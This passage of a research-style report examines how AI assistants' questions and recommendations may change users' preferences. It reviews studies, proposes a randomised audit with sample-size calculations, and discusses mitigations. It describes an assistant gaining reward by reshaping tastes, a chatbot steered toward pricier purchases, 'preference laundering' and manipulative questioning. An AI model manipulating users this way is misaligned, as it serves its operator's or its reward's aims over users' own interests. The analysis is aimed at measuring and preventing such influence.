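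The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a recommendation can put two hours of comedy in front of someone, while a question about comedy takes five seconds to answer. The experiments on wording and starting points found that questions change people's answers, but provided little evidence about lasting tastes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from psychological research that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation", but much of the research they cite on framing and question order measured immediate answers. They also report that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, so a series of questions is more likely to affect the man choosing his first stroller than someone who has loved documentaries for twenty years.

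A question could have a larger effect indirectly, because the service uses the answers to choose what it shows the user. Suppose the assistant never asks the documentary lover about documentaries, records her as a comedy fan, and the service shows her comedies for a year. By the end she may well prefer them. Exposure would then have turned a selection effect into a preference change.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) supports one link in this chain with a large randomised field experiment. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose that changed users' behaviour. The recommendation system treated that behaviour as information about them and rearranged their feeds, which kept them more engaged after the campaign ended. However, the intervention was a campaign rather than a set of questions, and higher engagement with a different feed doesn't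 prove that anyone's tastes had changed.

Evidence for the last step, that exposure changes taste, often comes from simulations. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 language-model agents browse a service that recommended only action and horror films. The agents came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. The paper interprets this as its agents reproducing a known effect of repeated exposure. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to repetition, so the result is weak evidence about what a person would want after seeing the same pages.

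No one seems to have trained a question-picking policy on real users' approval and then measured those users' tastes weeks later. Until someone does, the claim that such a policy would change preferences rests partly on a sound argument about incentives and partly on a guess about how easily questions influence people.

### Which changes are legitimate

Even a perfect measurement of how a user's tastes changed would not show whether the change was bad. A user who starts with comedies and discovers Iranian cinema through a good assistant has also changed, and she may be grateful. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately shape what children value, and that public health campaigns try to change people's taste for smoking. An assistant forbidden to affect its users' preferences could not explain to the man with the strollers why weight matters.

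*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by the method of influence. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often works covertly or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. By this distinction, the leading question and the false report of a booking are manipulation. The boot shop whose assistant truthfully explains tread depth but never mentions width is harder to classify, because the customer evaluates a good reason but the shop has chosen which reasons she hears.

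Another proposal is to ask whether the person endorses the change. But she often can't judge a taste before she has had it, and afterwards she may approve only because the change succeeded. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second problem with Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he would rate being shown conspiracy theories −100 and being left alone 10. Afterwards, he would rate being shown more of them 100 and being left alone −100. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points of real-time reward, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

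The paper gives Diana, the tired woman on the couch, exactly the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. But a rule based only on ratings and how they change must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them requires information beyond the numbers, for example that exercise is good for Diana and that the theories are false.

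A critic could reply that the description is incomplete, and that a fuller one would include the facts that separate the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the description being incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could write down all such facts for a system that deals with politics, hobbies, travel and everything else its users bring up.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in interpreting data on moral preferences that shifted over time. It argues that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes and perhaps ignore others, and that the right statistical treatment depends on which kind has occurred. If someone has thought a question through, her later answers deserve more weight, but if she is merely inconsistent, the system should smooth out the variation. The system may not be able to distinguish these cases from her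 answers alone.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually instils its owner's aims in users and then serves those aims as if they were the users' own wishes. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't report a case. In the two-evening example, the user's new love of comedy might be a happy discovery, but the assistant would have led her to it whether or not it suited her, because comedy was what the service had in stock.

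## How to test a deployed assistant for this influence, and how to limit it

A film service logs what it offers its users and what they watch. If a documentary lover starts watching many comedies, the service may have changed her taste, or she may have picked the best of what it offered. Researchers have studied this problem in recommender systems for years, often using simulations in which they know what each user wants.

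### Why logs alone cannot settle the question

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. The users favoured items near the top of the list, so a first-placed film worth 0.5 to a user narrowly beat a second-placed film worth 0.8. When the service trained its recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. When it retrained the recommender at every step, on choices its own lists had influenced, users' choices kept growing more alike than their tastes justified, and users got no more value from what they chose.

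In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) assumed that tastes respond to exposure. In their simulation, clicking on an item moved the user's interest in it slightly one way, and ignoring the item moved it the other way. The system chose five of 100 items to show at each step. Every selection method except random choice soon narrowed both the list and the user's strongest interests to the same five items.

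In both simulations, people ended up choosing from a narrower range. An analyst with only the click data couldn't tell which set of users had changed their tastes.

Chaney and colleagues recommend at least recording what the system showed. If a user watched two documentaries in a hundred visits, it matters whether the service offered her four or forty. But the offers aren't random. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that whether, where and to whom a recommender shows an item depends on its earlier estimate of the item's appeal. Similarly, an adaptive assistant may ask about documentaries mainly when earlier answers suggest that the user likes them.

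Some researchers have tried to remove the recommender's influence from the data afterwards. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) tries to recover people's true ratings from a single snapshot of a ratings table, which can't show change over time. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) follows the feedback loop step by step, but assumes that a user's true preferences stay the same throughout. Such methods may recover a stable taste from distorted data, but they can't show that the taste has changed.

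A service can get better evidence by sometimes ignoring its estimates. The KuaiRand dataset includes videos that a video service inserted into users' feeds at random. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* uses these to compare videos, but notes that the users' viewing histories still come from the ordinary, recommended feed.

### What recent audits have measured

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined six months of logs from a news app that asks new users for their interests. Among 698 users with enough data, 77% had listed the category they went on to click most. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because many people read the same popular categories. Swapping the users' lists at random still gave 62%.

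Only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's logged recommendations, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. Most clicks came through headlines and other parts of the app. The app also kept no history of edits to users' profiles, only the current version. Park therefore makes no causal claim, and the data can't show whether different opening questions would have led people to read different news.

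Two audits of ChatGPT examined how entries get into its memory, which serves as a kind of user profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched users' messages for requests such as "remember" and found no such request for 96% of 2,050 entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that the system had extracted about 95% of 7,051 memory updates without a direct command. Users may therefore have a profile they never deliberately wrote, but these figures don't measure the entries' accuracy or how the assistant's questions affected them.

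### A randomised audit

To find out what the questions do, a company can assign them by chance:

1. Before the first question, randomly assign each new user to the assistant's usual policy or to neutral questions drawn at random. Assign a third group to no questions, to test whether questioning of any kind has an effect.
2. Save each user's profile after the interview, along with every question and answer.
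3. Ask everyone the same neutral questions straight away, and keep the answers out of the profile.
4. Ask the same questions again several weeks later, and record what people choose when the assistant is not involved.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average. The company can make them more alike by sorting users by age or country, then assigning them at random within each category.

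In this invented example, the first figure in each cell is for the usual policy and the second is for random questions.

| Effect | Profile says "comedy fan" | Prefers comedy on the neutral questions, same day | Same questions, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | 55% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Response effect | 55% and 50% | 50% and 50%, or a gap that fades | 50% and 50% |
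| Preference change | 55% and 50% | 55% and 50% | 55% and 50% |

The saved answers distinguish a selection effect from a response effect. If users' interview answers match their neutral answers, and the profile is wrong only about subjects the assistant never raised, the cause is selection. If users told the assistant they preferred comedy and then said otherwise on the neutral version, the wording or order probably affected their answers. People also contradict themselves by chance, so contradictions indicate a response effect only if they are more common under one policy than under the other.

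The effects can occur together. If the gap were ten points in the profiles, five points on the same day and still five points six weeks later, that would suggest that about half of the original gap came from a change in preferences.

The company also has to control what people see during those six weeks. If it uses the profiles to recommend films, users labelled as comedy fans will see more comedies, and a later gap could come from the films. Randomly giving half of each group recommendations that ignore the profile would separate the influence of the films from the effect being tested. If the gap appeared only among users whose recommendations used the profile, the films would be the likely cause.

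Later viewing also needs careful interpretation. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment lasting more than six months in which recommendations doubled the effect of exposure to a film on whether people watched it. They also changed people's beliefs about films they hadn't seen. Someone who starts watching more comedies may therefore have learned that the service has good ones, without any change in how much they like comedy.

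The first set of neutral questions could affect the later answers. Giving those questions to only a random half of each group would test for this, though the same-day comparison would then need twice as many users.

The audit should also count how often each user's profile differs from her own neutral answers, because group averages can hide individual errors. An assistant could label the right share of users as comedy fans but give the label to the wrong people.

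#### How many users the audit needs

To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of users with a given profile label takes about 1,560 users per group, and detecting a rise of 2.5 points takes about four times as many. If only 60% of users return for the later questions, the company has to start with 2,600 per group, and it should check that similar kinds of people drop out under both policies.

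With 1,560 users per group, the margin of error around a difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so even if the groups gave identical neutral answers six weeks later, the audit could not rule out a lasting change of three points. The company should also choose in advance which label to test. If it tests twenty labels at the 5% level, it will get one false alarm on average even when the policies have the same effect.

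Salvi and colleagues' experiment on sponsored books had about 400 people in each condition. A profile audit of that size would reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more.

#### Whether anyone has published such an audit

A limited search in October 2026 found no published audit that randomly assigned users of a commercial assistant to different question policies and compared their profiles. The search used three queries on the preprint server arXiv, for papers from 2025 onwards, and one general web query. It did not cover news reports and could have missed a study. Companies may also run such tests without publishing them.

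In the closest experiment found for this report, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. They randomly assigned people to ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer users towards more expensive items. On average, people who used a chatbot spent more than the search group, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more. The products had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups. The experiment measured spending and didn't vary the chatbots' questions separately.

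Outside auditors could adapt methods from other studies. *AI Pandering* (2026) has language models play people with different political views to test whether ChatGPT and Grok tailor their answers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), real users pasted the same 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Auditors can't control how a company's assistant chooses its questions, but they could randomly assign new users either to answer those questions or to begin by fully describing their tastes.

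### Changing how the assistant asks and interprets questions

A company can limit the influence of its assistant's questions before any audit. To reduce selection effects, the assistant can open with questions that don't depend on the user's answers. These can come from a fixed list, which makes profiles easier to compare, or be chosen at random, which covers subjects a fixed list would leave out. Danaf and colleagues also included independent first questions among their conditions for reliable estimates of average tastes.

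Some randomly chosen questions will be less useful to the person answering them. In the MovieLens sign-up trial, members who saw mostly random films had to look through many more pages than those who saw popular ones. This drawback may be smaller when people can answer any question, as in Bose and colleagues' tests, where random questions did almost as well as carefully chosen ones.

Asking each user one random question also reveals little about that user's preferences. If a service covers twenty genres and asks each of 10,000 new users about one at random, it gets about 500 answers about documentaries. That is enough to estimate how many users like documentaries, but 95% of those who love them won't be asked.

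Randomness doesn't always protect users. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to a recommender with perfect information about users' interests, those interests drifted faster, because the noise led the system to items with stronger effects. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The assistant in Banchio and colleagues' model also chose its first offer at random, but with probabilities that protected the platform's earnings. A company that uses random questions as a safeguard should set their probabilities without regard to profit.

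In Danaf and colleagues' simulation, leaving out the first two menus distorted the estimates. Keeping every answer prevents this error, but it can't supply answers about a subject the assistant never raised.

Storing every answer also reduces privacy, especially when people discuss their health or politics. If a user deletes an answer, the later questions still reflect it, so removing only that answer can bias the remaining record. The service could delete the later answers too, or ask a few of the questions again.

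For response effects, the company can include wording and order in its model of how people answer. The experiment on illness values suggests how a correction might work. If the starting point has a weight of 0.19, then

value without a starting point = (recorded value − 0.19 × starting value) / 0.81

In the earlier example, the assistant recorded 0.52 for documentaries after starting at 0.2, and 0.56 for comedies after starting at 0.8. The formula gives about 0.60 and 0.50, which restores the user's real order. But a wrong weight can introduce a new error. With a weight of 0.37, the figure from the same experiment when it included everyone, the results would be 0.71 and 0.42.

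The company would have to measure the weight for its own questions by testing them on randomly chosen users. This is hard if a language model words the questions differently in every conversation. Using a small set of tested questions would make the correction easier but the conversation less natural. If the user had no preference before the question, the correction has no earlier value to recover.

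### Rewarding accuracy instead of the outcome

An assistant rewarded for sales or approval can increase its reward through any of the three effects. Rewarding it for an accurate profile instead removes much of the incentive to produce them, as in the earlier example about musicals. The evidence for this safeguard comes from theory and simulated users, and nobody appears to have tested it in a commercial assistant.

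The company also has to decide what counts as an accurate profile. If it compares profiles with what people watch months later, the assistant can score well by changing people's tastes to fit their profiles. The counterfactual method avoids this by comparing profiles with the answers people would have given under a default policy, but nobody can observe those answers directly.

A practical substitute would be to ask some users a few randomly chosen neutral questions before the assistant begins, hide the answers from it, and reward it for predicting them. The assistant couldn't raise its score by changing a user's taste afterwards. Leaving the hidden answers out of the profile wouldn't cause the error in Danaf and colleagues' simulation, because those answers don't affect which questions come next. But the extra questions take time, and the first few could influence later answers.

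The company might also lose money. In the premium-plan example, asking the fully revealing question instead of the vaguer one would halve the number of recommendations. If managers then kept whichever version of the assistant sold the most plans, they could restore the incentive that the new reward removed.

### Letting users see and correct the profile

A visible profile can help with selection and response effects, because a user can add a missing taste or withdraw an answer she didn't mean. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested corrections in two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what that choice suggested they liked. One group could accept or remove each statement, and another could change its strength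 on a five-level scale.

The researchers compared predictions for the same people with and without these corrections. For the moral dilemmas, accepting or removing statements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and changing their strength raised it by 2.3. For films, changing the strength raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but accepting or removing statements didn't help. The corrections were most useful when the system had seen only a few choices.

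In all four comparisons, people preferred the profiles that used their corrections, including in the one where accuracy did not improve. A user's approval of her profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The experiments measured accuracy only within a single session, so they don't show whether the corrections would still fit weeks later.

A displayed profile can also influence the person checking it. The system selected a level on the five-level scale before the participant responded. That level could act like the first offer in a series of health questions, and the experiments did not include a blank scale for comparison. People may also find a profile unsettling. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people found inferred profiles useful but also surprising or creepy.

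*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied a profile of how people like to be asked. The system builds small apps, such as a trip planner, and marks places where the user might want something different. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. They said 63% of the preferences they rated had occurred to them only when they saw a mark. When they expressed a preference through a mark, they picked one of the system's options 79% of the time. The marks may have helped people discover what they wanted, or led them to accept what the system offered.

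Three of the twelve then used the system for six or seven sessions over three to four days. From the fourth session on, it used a profile of each person's preferences about questions, such as how noticeable or insistent they should be. All three broadly agreed with their profiles and preferred adjusting them with sliders over choosing individual question types. But a person's own history and the three participants' combined history predicted about equally well whether that person would respond to a mark. The study didn't compare the profiles with a fixed way of asking, so it can't show that they improved the results.

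Participants in the first study rated the marks they ignored and the marks they used as almost equally welcome. Some said that seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they already had. A system that learned only from their clicks might have stopped showing them those alternatives.
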